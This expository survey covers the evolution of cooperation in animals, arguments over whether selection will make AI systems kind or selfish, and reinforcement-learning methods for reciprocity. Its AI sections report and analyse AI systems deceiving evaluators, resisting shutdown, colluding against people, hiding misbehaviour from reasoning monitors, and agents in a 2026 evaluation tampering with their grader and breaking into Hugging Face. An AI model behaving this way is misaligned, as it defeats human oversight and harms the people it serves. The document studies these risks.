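Vampire bats provide better evidence of reciprocal help, though not of tit-for-tat. A bat that goes without blood for two or three nights can starve, and others in its roost may regurgitate some of their own meal for it. In a study published in 2013, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson spent two years withholding food from 20 bats in a captive colony, one at a time, and recording which others fed them. The amount of food a bat had received from another was 8.5 times better than relatedness at predicting how much it gave in return. This pattern could come from lasting friendships in which neither bat keeps count,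 and it doesn't show that a bat stops helping after one refusal.

Animals may also care too little about later rewards. In 2002 David Stephens and colleagues had blue jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. The birds reliably cooperated only if their partner reciprocated and the food accumulated for several rounds before they could eat it. When they could eat after each round, they tended to defect for the immediate gain. An animal that discounts the future this steeply behaves as if w were low, even if it will meet its partner many more times.

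Other animals respond to cheating by leaving. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but sometimes bite off mucus, which they prefer. Clients that can reach another cleaner often go there next time, while those that can't tend to chase the cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players may opt out for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Opting out is then the best reply to a defector, so a client with other cleaners nearby doesn't need to retaliate.

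Retaliation has also turned out to matter less in animal fights than Maynard Smith and Price supposed. They had used their "retaliator" strategy to explain why most fights cause no serious injury. According to Leimar and McNamara, how dangerously an animal fights depends mainly on how much future reproduction it has to lose. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably sisters, because only one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps suffer worse injuries in species where fewer females emerge in each fig.

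### Simulations without data

The shortage of animal examples supports Arnold's wider criticism in *Explaining Altruism* that hardly any of the many computer simulations of altruism have been successfully applied in empirical research. He blames Axelrod's influence in particular. Researchers could take Axelrod's model, change a few assumptions and publish a new result without checking whether any animal or society met those assumptions.

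His argument is roughly this:

1. A simulation explains how a real trait evolved only if researchers can check whether it represents the real process correctly.
2. To check this, they need to measure such things as payoffs, error rates and how often individuals meet.
3. Small changes to these values can reverse the outcome of a simulation of reciprocity.
4. For most real cases of cooperation, nobody has measured them accurately enough.
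5. So most of these simulations do not explain how real cooperation evolved.

The models strongly support the third step. One percentage point of noise lets unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players in long games, and a slightly different set of competitors can change which strategy wins. Even the assumed form of the game may be wrong. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* shows that cooperators and defectors can coexist in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma if cooperators have a higher intrinsic growth rate. A biologist who measured only the payoffs from their encounters would wrongly predict that the cooperators would die out.

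Arnold acknowledges that simulations have other uses, such as proving that something is possible. Axelrod's tournaments showed that a simple reciprocator can do well among selfish competitors, which many people had doubted. Simulations can also expose gaps in verbal arguments, and they gave Milinski and Stephens something definite to test. But a simulation in which tit-for-tat spreads is weak evidence that people or animals evolved to use it, unless someone has shown that their mistakes, partners and payoffs resemble those in the model.

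## Whether evolution gives reason to expect kind or selfish AI

Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn opposite predictions from the evolution of human cooperation. Some hope AI systems will become kind for roughly the reasons people did, while others expect competition to make them selfish. Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether selection acts on AI systems at all, which traits it rewards if it does, and who benefits when the systems cooperate.

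### The argument for kindness

The hopeful argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human ancestors lived among others who could help, shun or punish them, and selection in these conditions made people partly kind.
2. AI systems also develop in social conditions, because they deal with people and other agents, and because training rewards behaviour that people approve of.
3. Similar pressures tend to produce similar dispositions.
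4. So AI systems may become kind, especially if developers try to make them so.

The first premise is true but incomplete. Ruthless people exist but have not taken over, apparently because others learn to recognise them and refuse to deal with them. But the same history also left people willing to free-ride and favour their own group, so AI systems that repeated it would presumably acquire those habits too.

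The second premise equates winning someone's approval with living alongside them. Neighbours who deal with a false friend for years will probably find him out, but a person who rates an AI system's answer may see only that answer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings rewards flattery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues optimistically that AI systems are unlikely to want to dominate anyone, because developers select them for usefulness, which makes them submissive or sycophantic. But a sycophantic system could be unselfish without being kind, since praising someone's bad business plan doesn't help them.

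The AI safety researcher Nate Soares rejects the third premise. He thinks people are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because kindness helped them find allies. Other traits could also have won allies, such as a record of honesty or a mind whose workings others can inspect. An AI system under pressure to be a good partner might acquire one of these traits without coming to care about anyone.

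Even a system that adopted some of its partners' goals would need some level of patience with partners who let it down, some definition of cheating and some defence against exploitation. Soares argues that the human versions of these depend on details of ancestral life and of the brain. For example, people may feel others' pain because they understand other minds with the same mental machinery they use to understand their own. A program built differently might predict someone's pain accurately without having anything like sympathy.

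He also doubts that kindness would survive if an AI system examined its own values. If training had made the system considerate only towards people it can see, it might notice the inconsistency and either extend its consideration to everyone else or discard that consideration as a quirk. Small changes in how it resolves such conflicts could greatly affect how it behaves.

### Whether developers could train kindness deliberately

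One reply to Soares accepts that blindly evolving AI systems in a social environment would be a bad way to make them kind. But evolution gave people innate drives and a capacity to learn rather than giving them their values directly, and most people come to care about others through these as they grow up. Researchers might find out how this works and adapt it for AI systems without copying every detail. Another commentator compared this to the Wright brothers, who learned from birds without having to repeat their evolution.

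The same line of thought led to a rough estimate of the task's difficulty. If one person in a thousand is kind enough to trust with great power, finding that person takes about ten halvings of the candidates. Another participant guessed that between one person in ten and one in 100 million could be trusted to treat weaker beings well, or about 3 to 27 halvings. These small numbers are less encouraging than they may seem, because the calculation starts with people, who already have human brains and upbringings, and assumes that whoever does the selecting can recognise real kindness.

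The Wright brothers comparison comes from a discussion of why people have remained fairly kind while becoming much more capable. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, yet many still choose to have them. People also adopt children, give to distant strangers and try to save tigers from extinction. Perhaps an agent can also become far more intelligent without abandoning the goals its training gave it.

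Critics replied that people do not try very hard to reproduce their genes. A man with two children could increase his number of offspring by 10,000 per cent by fathering 200 more through sperm donation, but hardly any men attempt this. If evolution had been a designer trying to maximise offspring, it would have failed. Kindness to unrelated strangers may be one of the failures, and people are glad of it because they judge it by their own values. AI developers would be in evolution's position, and they might not like how a system departed from its training.

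One participant explained human kindness with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's argument that cooperators often meet other cooperators, because children tend to live near their parents and people imitate successful neighbours. A powerful AI system has little reason to think its choices are correlated with those of humans in this way. Copies of one system, however, will usually behave alike, so the argument gives more reason to expect them to cooperate with each other than to be kind to people.

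### The argument for selfishness

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published the best-known evolutionary argument for pessimism. Its main steps are these:

1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates.
2. AI systems meet these three conditions.
3. Competition between companies and between armed forces will weaken attempts to select for safety.
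4. Selection usually favours selfishness, and the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature would not make AI systems altruistic towards humans.
5. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He says an AI system that automates someone's work and leaves them jobless is often selfish. The power loom would also count as selfish by that standard. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since a system could be selfish in this sense without tending to resist human control.

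Hendrycks's more worrying prediction is that competition will favour AI systems with looser rules of conduct. A company might tell its system never to break the law, while a rival might tell its system only to avoid getting caught. The second system has more options, so it may earn more and attract more imitators. For the same reason, he expects competition to favour systems that deceive people, acquire power and make themselves difficult to switch off.

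### Why the usual sources of altruism might not protect humans

Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms that explain cooperation in nature and finds that most would not help people. He expects direct and indirect reciprocity to work only while humans have something to offer, and points out that people seldom cooperate with ravens. AI systems could still gain by reciprocating with one another, which would leave humans out.

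Kin selection could lead AI systems to favour their relatives, which would mean favouring each other over people. Relatedness is close to one between two copies of the same system and close to zero between an AI system and a person. Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, but the correct rule supports his conclusion.

His objection to group selection is similar. A group of humans and AI systems would outcompete a group of AI systems alone only if the humans contributed something. If they did not, competition between groups would favour leaving them out. Such competition might also encourage hostility towards outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack those of other troops.

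Hendrycks does not think that greater intelligence would solve the problem by making AI systems more moral. It would do so only if there were moral truths that reason could discover, those truths were good for humans, and the systems acted on them. An AI system trying to maximise the world's total happiness might decide that digital minds could produce more of it with the same energy, and replace people with them.

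This analysis is incomplete because a disposition can outlast the conditions that made it useful. People feel sympathy for animals that will never repay them, probably because humans evolved to feel sympathy for one another. An AI system that learned to help people while it depended on them might likewise keep helping them after it became independent.

Selection could still remove the habit if helping reduced a system's spread. Suppose 99 per cent of AI systems help people, and helpful systems leave 1 per cent fewer successors than the others in each generation. Their share would fall to half after about 457 generations. That many human generations would take more than ten thousand years, but Hendrycks points out that AI generations could be very short. Whether the habit lasts depends on how much it reduces a system's spread and how often systems are replaced.

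He is more hopeful about three other safeguards: better incentives in training, an artificial "conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and institutions. Early humans banded together against individuals who tried to dominate them, and AI systems might restrain one another in the same way. But he warns that systems able to do this could also collude against people.

### Breeding and blind selection

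Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, heritable traits and differences in reproduction. Dogs also meet these conditions, yet many kinds of dog became the opposite of selfish because breeders selected them for obedience and low aggression, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing.

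Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition, which includes deliberate breeding, to show that selection will act on AI systems. But when he argues that selection produces selfishness, he relies mostly on evidence from wild organisms, which nobody bred for good behaviour. The first two premises can therefore be true without supporting the fourth.

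AI development also differs from evolution in the wild, where organisms inherit most of their traits from their parents, with small random changes. AI developers borrow ideas from rivals, make large changes deliberately and sometimes start from scratch. Selfishness is therefore less likely to build up unnoticed over many generations.

Boudry and Friederich observed that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that AI systems now play a growing part in designing their successors. Humans still decide which designs receive computing resources, so they control selection even where they no longer control variation. Boudry and Friederich consider control of selection more important than control of variation.

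Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if humans lost that control, and AI systems could copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power, the systems best at spreading and resisting shutdown would become more common. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. The results would then depend on those systems' goals, which might differ from people's.

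If Boudry and Friederich are right, the evolutionary argument for selfish AI fails under present conditions, but AI systems might still become selfish for other reasons. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that this second argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

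### What buyers and developers can see

Hendrycks's third premise, that competition weakens safety, does not hold for every technology. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers avoid airlines with bad records, regulators set minimum standards, and accidents can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

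These examples are good evidence that competition need not favour dangerous products, but plane crashes are hard to hide. Hendrycks gives the contrasting example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. Buyers and regulators wanted cleaner cars, but a car only had to appear clean to pass the tests. People who want safe products can therefore select for them only as well as they can recognise them.

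This is harder with AI systems, because even their developers do not fully understand how they work. Boudry and Friederich reply that ignorance of how a system works does not by itself create selection for selfishness. They note that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genetics, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. However, an AI system, unlike a potato, might behave differently when someone is testing it.

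An AI system that can hide its selfishness might do so to avoid elimination. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument nearly circular, since a system would have to be selfish already to have that motive. But selection can favour deception without any prior motive. If some systems happen to give evaluators an exaggerated impression of their work, and evaluators give more resources to systems that impress them, exaggeration will spread.

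### Putting the argument into a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complains that Hendrycks reached an extreme conclusion, a probability of doom above 80 per cent, without a formal model. Cowen wants any such model to assume that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He also wants it to assume that people can use contracts like those between employers and employees, which reward an agent for good results. If AI systems shirked altogether, people could stop investing in them.

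The demand is reasonable, because the verbal argument doesn't show how strong the opposing pressures are. But the second assumption already depends on people being able to recognise good results and withhold something the system needs.

Harris's model includes a version of the first assumption. AI systems design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each design receives. Without further assumptions, the designs' success, or fitness, need not increase over time, because a system might design worse successors. But if fitness among reachable designs has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself, fitness approaches that limit.

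In this model, deception spreads if it adds to a system's fitness. Suppose two designs start with equal shares of the computing power. One does work worth 10 and evaluators rate it at 10, while the other does work worth 9 but deceives evaluators into rating it at 11. If each design grows in proportion to its rating, the deceptive one has 72 per cent of the computing power after ten rounds. A third design that did work worth 10 and exaggerated it by 2 would outgrow both. Selection therefore favours deception together with real ability, so people could find AI systems increasingly useful while the systems became more deceptive.

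Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would help only if AI systems could not tamper with the scoring. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 with roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that AI agents can target automatic scoring, but it doesn't show that selection over many generations made them deceptive.

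Lo and Zhao also modelled when selection would favour AI systems that help humans. In their model, some running copies of an AI system use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything to make more copies. Copies from one lineage share software and equipment, so a single fault can disable them all. If people then restore the helpful copies first, helping acts as insurance against such faults.

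A simplified example shows how this can outweigh the loss of resources. In three generations out of four, each self-directed copy leaves three successors and each helpful copy leaves two. In the fourth, a fault disables the whole lineage, and people restore only the helpful copies, which leave one successor each. A lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest at first but disappears after the first fault. A lineage of only helpful copies grows by an average of 68 per cent a generation. The highest average growth, 71 per cent, comes from a lineage that is three quarters helpful and one quarter self-directed.

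The advantage disappears if self-directed copies can also recover, whether because people restore them by mistake or because they can repair themselves. With these numbers, selection favours no helpfulness once a self-directed copy leaves an average of at least half a successor after a fault. Lo and Zhao likewise find that helpfulness evolves only if people choose accurately enough which systems to restore and the systems still depend enough on people.

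These conditions can weaken over time. AI systems may learn to recover on their own, or become so numerous that people can restore only a small share of them. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, which is a public goods problem because checking takes effort while everyone benefits from the result. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining.

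When evaluators make mistakes, severe penalties for bad behaviour can favour AI systems that only appear to comply. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

Lo and Zhao's model supports part of each side's case. As Cowen expected, human choices can make helpful AI systems more successful, even if the systems have no concern for people. But Hendrycks's warning about reciprocity also holds, since being helpful can stop being an advantage once AI systems no longer need human support. The model can't show how soon that might happen, because the timing depends on how quickly real AI systems become independent and how well people can judge them.

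### Who benefits from the cooperation

Selection for cooperation doesn't automatically benefit everyone. Breeders have produced fighting dogs that are loyal to their owners and vicious towards other animals and people. Similarly, Boudry and Friederich argue that an armed force could keep complete control over which of its AI systems it copied and still select the most lethal ones.

In a market, developers and their customers do most of the selecting, and they favour systems that serve the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. A company might prefer an AI negotiator that is honest with the company but misleads its suppliers. Cowen doubts that most people want ruthless assistants, and many probably don't, but a supplier who loses money through such a negotiator has no say in whether the company keeps using it.

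Cooperation among AI systems can also harm people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted together, and most of the mechanisms Hendrycks examined would favour cooperation between similar AI systems over cooperation with humans. Better cooperation between AI systems would therefore benefit people only if the systems also had a reason to consider those they weren't cooperating with.

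## Learning agents built to reciprocate

AI systems might come to cooperate through selection among many of them, but a single program can also learn to cooperate or defect through reinforcement learning. When two programs learn at the same time, each for its own reward, they usually both learn to defect.

### Why independent learners defect

Suppose Alice and Bob are learning programs in a long donation game, where cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 3. Alice's training favours whatever earns her more against Bob's current strategy. If her cooperation raises his chance of cooperating in the next round by r, she gains 3r points on average in return for the 1 she gave up, so cooperating earns her more than defecting only if r is more than one third.

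At the start of training, both programs choose more or less at random, so r is close to zero and both learn to defect. Once both always defect, r is exactly zero, and a program that occasionally tries cooperating only loses points. Alice's training treats Bob as a fixed part of her environment, so it doesn't account for the possibility that Bob would learn to cooperate if she first learned to reciprocate.

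Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found this result in 1996 with Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run reward of each action. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 pairs of learners to measure how often it happens. The learners began with random strategies for responding to the last round. Each repeatedly tried a slightly different strategy and kept it if it earned more. When cooperating gave the partner 2 points and took 1 from the cooperator, only about 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Pairs that started by always defecting kept defecting.

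Independent learners sometimes do learn to cooperate. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 result by Bertrand and colleagues in which Q-learners learned win-stay lose-shift. But these learners started with optimistic estimates of their rewards and trained against themselves.

One remedy is to reward each program for the total that both players earn. Duque and colleagues tried this in a negotiation game where an item might be worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. Each player bids between 0 and 5 for it. If the bids add up to more than 5, the players share the item in proportion to their bids. If both bid 5, each gets half the item, which is worth 2.5 to one and 0.5 to the other. If the player who values it less bids nothing, the other gets the full 5. Over many items, both earn more this way as long as each is the one who values the item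 more half the time. Programs trained on their own rewards bid high for everything. Programs trained on the total did well with each other, but they had never learned to retaliate, so the selfish programs exploited them.

### Training against partners that don't learn

Treating a partner's strategy as fixed does no harm if it never changes. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a library of more than 170 existing ones, none of which learned from one match to the next. Most of the training worked like selective breeding. In each of 500 generations, 40 versions of a strategy played the opponents, and the best 10 were kept and used to make new versions.

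In a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 176 strategies and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, trained strategies took the top 11 places. Tit-for-tat didn't win any of the 50,000 repetitions. The best strategy was a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.96 points a round, close to the 3 that full cooperation would bring. When the table could use only the last round, training produced grim, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects in every later round.

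Like tit-for-tat, the best trained strategies retaliated quickly and didn't defect first, but they also exploited weaker opponents. The winner outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, whereas tit-for-tat never outscores an opponent. A program that always defects outscored about 162 and still finished outside the top 15 on points.

Longer memory also helped in the simulations in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026), which combined Q-learning with selection. Strategies that responded to the last two rounds made up 61 per cent of the population. Cooperation collapsed once more than about 15 per cent of moves went wrong.

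Harper and colleagues' strategies and the computer-trained ones in Glynatsi and colleagues' tournaments had already played many of their opponents during training, so their success doesn't show how two programs could learn to cooperate with each other.

### Tit-for-tat in games with many moves

Copying a partner's last move makes sense only if each move is clearly either cooperative or uncooperative. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. Taking any coin earns a point, but taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose more than a point. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone over many steps, and no single step to the left or right counts as defection.

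In 2017 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich adapted tit-for-tat to such games. Their method has three steps:

1. Before play, train one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to maximise both players' total reward, and another to maximise only the player's own.
2. During play, follow the cooperative policy, and estimate how much the partner gains whenever it departs from that policy.
3. When these gains pass a threshold, switch to the selfish policy for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, and then return to cooperation.

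The resulting agents cooperated with each other and were hard to exploit. The threshold keeps small errors in the estimates from setting off repeated retaliation. But the method assumes that the agent knows its partner's rewards and that both have the same idea of cooperation. If two drivers can avoid a collision by both keeping left or both keeping right, a partner who learned the other convention could look like a defector.

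In 2018, Jacob Crandall and colleagues addressed the problem of differing conventions by letting players talk. Their algorithm, S#, first uses the payoffs to work out a set of strategies, such as taking turns or punishing defection. It keeps using a strategy only while the results meet its current expectations. Because each strategy has a simple meaning, S# can also announce it, for example by proposing a deal or threatening to retaliate. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they bind nobody and do not change the payoffs.

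When people and S# could exchange messages, they cooperated about as much as pairs of people did, and considerably more than they did without messages. Two copies of S# cooperated even more, partly because they kept their agreements more reliably than people did. S# chose from messages its designers had written, so this method is difficult to extend to situations the designers did not foresee.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

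LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", makes a program take its partner's learning into account. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁, the numbers that define its behaviour, to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ are the partner's present parameters. A LOLA learner instead adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

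where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner's own learning is about to take. This step depends on θ₁, so the calculation includes the effect of Alice's behaviour on what Bob learns.

Suppose, for example, that Alice and Bob play the donation game, and Bob currently cooperates in half the rounds, at random. Alice cooperates with probability r after he cooperates and always defects after he defects. Bob's average payoff is 3r − 1 times his rate of cooperation, so he learns to cooperate more if r is above one third and less if it is below. The table assumes he changes his rate by a tenth of 3r − 1 in each learning step.

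| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's average now** | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| **Bob's cooperation after one learning step** | 46% | 58% |
| **Alice's average after that step** | 1.29 | 1.39 |

An ordinary learner compares the figures in the first row and reciprocates less, while a LOLA learner compares those in the last row and reciprocates more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

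LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters, which a rival agent's developer is unlikely to share. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, so LOLA is impractical for language models.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that LOLA learners cooperated when they simulated a few of their partner's learning steps, but did badly when they simulated many. Each was then trying to extort the other. When the researchers froze one of these policies and trained an ordinary learner against it, that learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

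### Learning from the partner's changes

Meulemans and colleagues proposed a method that does not need the partner's parameters. Their agent plays a series of complete repeated games, called episodes, and remembers all of them, while its partner updates its behaviour between episodes. The agent can therefore learn from experience how its actions influence what the partner learns.

Partners usually learn from a batch of B games played in parallel, so an action in one game can affect later rewards in all of them. The method raises or lowers the probability of each action according to this credit:

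credit = (1/B) × (remaining rewards in the same game + rewards from all B games in later episodes).

The update follows the expected sum, over all actions, of ∇ log π(a | h) × credit, where π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. The term ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely.

Suppose B is 10, and a defection in one game earns the agent 2 extra points now but teaches the partner behavior that later loses the agent half a point in each of the ten games. The defection's credit is (2 − 5)/10, or −0.3, so the agent learns to avoid it. A rule that counted only the game in which the defection happened would give it 2 − 0.5, or +1.5, and encourage it.

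Agents trained this way against ordinary learners became extortioners. They first induced their partners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end. But when two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained with a mix of ordinary and learning-aware partners cooperated with the learning-aware ones and extorted the rest, without being told which kind they faced.

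Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other only when they also trained with ordinary learners, which they could exploit. A group made up entirely of learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection, because no agent could observe a partner learning from one episode to the next and so discover that reciprocity would change the partner's behaviour.

In the same mixed groups, agents trained with an earlier method, M-FOS, ended up defecting, as did agents trained with a version of the new rule that ignored the parallel games. Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game in which two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Their agents shared the cleaning more fairly than those trained with the earlier methods and less often "zapped" each other, which freezes a player for a while. When paired with ordinary learners, their agents still made the learners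 do most of the cleaning, but the learners earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. The results with neural networks come from only five training runs for each method.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents can learn to cooperate without this special update rule. The agents trained against a varied pool of fixed strategies and other learners, so they had to work out during each game whom they were facing. They learned to adapt within a game, which allowed agents trained against them to extort them. When two extortioners played each other, each again shaped the other towards cooperation.

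### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues found a simpler way to influence a partner's learning. Their method uses advantages, where the advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the agent expects on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ with

A₁ + βγHA₂.

A₂ is the partner's advantage in the current round, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the extra term. H is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, so it is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected. The method assumes that partners try to maximise their own reward and choose an action more often when they expect more reward from it.

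Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for Alice and +3 for Bob, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If Alice's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, H = 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The total is −1 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 3, or about 3.6, so training makes cooperation more likely. If her advantage was −1 in both rounds instead, the total is about −5.6, and training makes cooperation less likely. Training therefore reinforces an action that helps Bob when things have gone well for Alice, and discourages it when they have gone badly.

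In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. In the negotiation game, they cooperated with each other without letting a constant defector exploit them. Duque and colleagues also tested the agents in a harder game, in which seven players eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the agent played with two programs that overharvest. The agents scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and the best alternative method scored 0.94. But the 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run might do worse.

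Advantage Alignment can steer learners away from permanent mutual defection early in training, but it can't get them out once they are there. Permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium and, by one of the method's theorems, the extra term has no effect on average at any Nash equilibrium.

With more than two players, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds up the advantages of all the other players and multiplies the sum by the same H, so the extra term doesn't distinguish partners who helped from those who free-rode. Tit-for-tat has a similar problem in a public goods game, although these agents might still learn to treat different partners differently.

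### Training language models to reciprocate

Language models learn from human writing and often cooperate before any training on games, but training each one to maximise its own reward can make it greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found this with several open-source models in all three games they tested: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which let players exchange messages. They called the moves in the prisoner's dilemma A and B so that a model couldn't simply recognise the game.

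These models, which ordinary training had made greedy, could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI. Without that training, GPT-OSS-120B was too cooperative when set to reason only briefly.

Piche and colleagues then trained models with Advantage Alignment. To estimate advantages, they ran several complete games with the same random events, such as the values of the items, and compared each game's rewards with the average of the others. Any difference in rewards then came from the players' choices. They also had each model play some games against earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its most recent behavior.

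The resulting models cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners. The researchers then froze one of them and trained another model to earn as much as possible against it. The second model learned to cooperate rather than exploit the first. Training requires both players' rewards, which a developer has if the model plays against copies of itself, but afterwards the model needs only what it can observe. All three games had two players, so these results do not show how such models would behave in larger groups.

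*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapts the idea of remembering several episodes. Its method, ShapeLLM, gives a language model a running written summary of both players' past moves, and this summary continues while training updates the partner's behaviour.

### Learning rules that weigh fairness

The methods so far keep selfish goals and change how an agent pursues them. McAvoy and colleagues changed the goals. Their learner, like the selfish ones in their simulations, tries small random changes to its strategy, but it judges each change by one of two standards. It keeps the change either if it increases the players' total payoff or if it reduces the difference between their payoffs. The probability of using the first standard is

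ω = exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the present difference between the players' average payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ at 0.1, the learner always aims for a higher total when payoffs are equal. It does so 61 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.1, and only 1 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.3.

This rule lets one learner lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. When both always defect, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fair learner starts to cooperate occasionally. Its partner then earns more than it does, so the fair learner prioritises fairness and favours changes that make its cooperation depend on the partner's. Eventually the selfish partner does best by cooperating. In the donation game, most pairs with one fair and one selfish learner ended up cooperating, even when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost.

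The rule needs both standards, total payoff and equality. A learner that used only total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and selfish partners exploited it. With only the equality standard, a learner tended to reach equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then made the learning rules compete. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, selfish learning won if pairs had fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their strategies. After about 60 opportunities, fair learning did better whatever the partner's rule. A selfish learner always earned at least as much as its fair partner, but selfish learners could still die out because they did badly when paired with each other. A developer who judged agents after a short trial might therefore choose selfish learners, even though fair ones would do better over a longer period.

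The researchers chose σ separately for each game in their main results, although a single value of 0.25 gave broadly similar results. The rule also requires a learner to tell whether a change would help or harm its partner, and to compare its partner's payoff with its own. Comparing payoffs is easy when both are in points but much harder if one side wants money and the other wants time.

People also seem to care about fairness when they learn. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 experiment on extortionate programs, in which people played 60 rounds. Cooperating raised people's earnings by the same amount against a strongly extortionate program as against a strongly generous one. People started out cooperating 31 per cent of the time with both, but by the end they cooperated 85 per cent of the time with the generous program and 33 per cent with the extortionate one. The difference disappeared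 when people knew in advance that they were playing a computer. Designers therefore can't assume that people will treat an artificial agent as fairly as they treat each other.

### Inferring what a partner values

Tit-for-tat responds only to what a partner did, whereas people also consider why. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that does something similar, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action that maximises

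U = own payoff + (partner's payoff × B),

where B is its estimate of the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If B is close to 1, it counts the partner's payoff as much as its own. If B is close to 0, it acts selfishly.

The agent updates B with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the previous probability of each type by how likely that type was to act as the partner did. Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator and can give Alice 3 points by giving up 1. He gives if 3B is more than 1, so B must be above one third. He starts with a probability of 50 per cent that Alice is a reciprocator like him, 25 per cent that she is selfish and 25 per cent that she is an unconditional altruist. If 5 per cent of moves go wrong, his estimates after seeing one move by Alice are these:

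| What Alice did | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist | Does Bob give next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave, moving first** | 66% | 2% | 33% | Yes |
| **Refused, moving first** | 9% | 86% | 5% | No |
| **Refused, after Bob had refused** | 66% | 33% | 2% | Yes |
| **Gave, after Bob had refused** | 9% | 5% | 86% | No |

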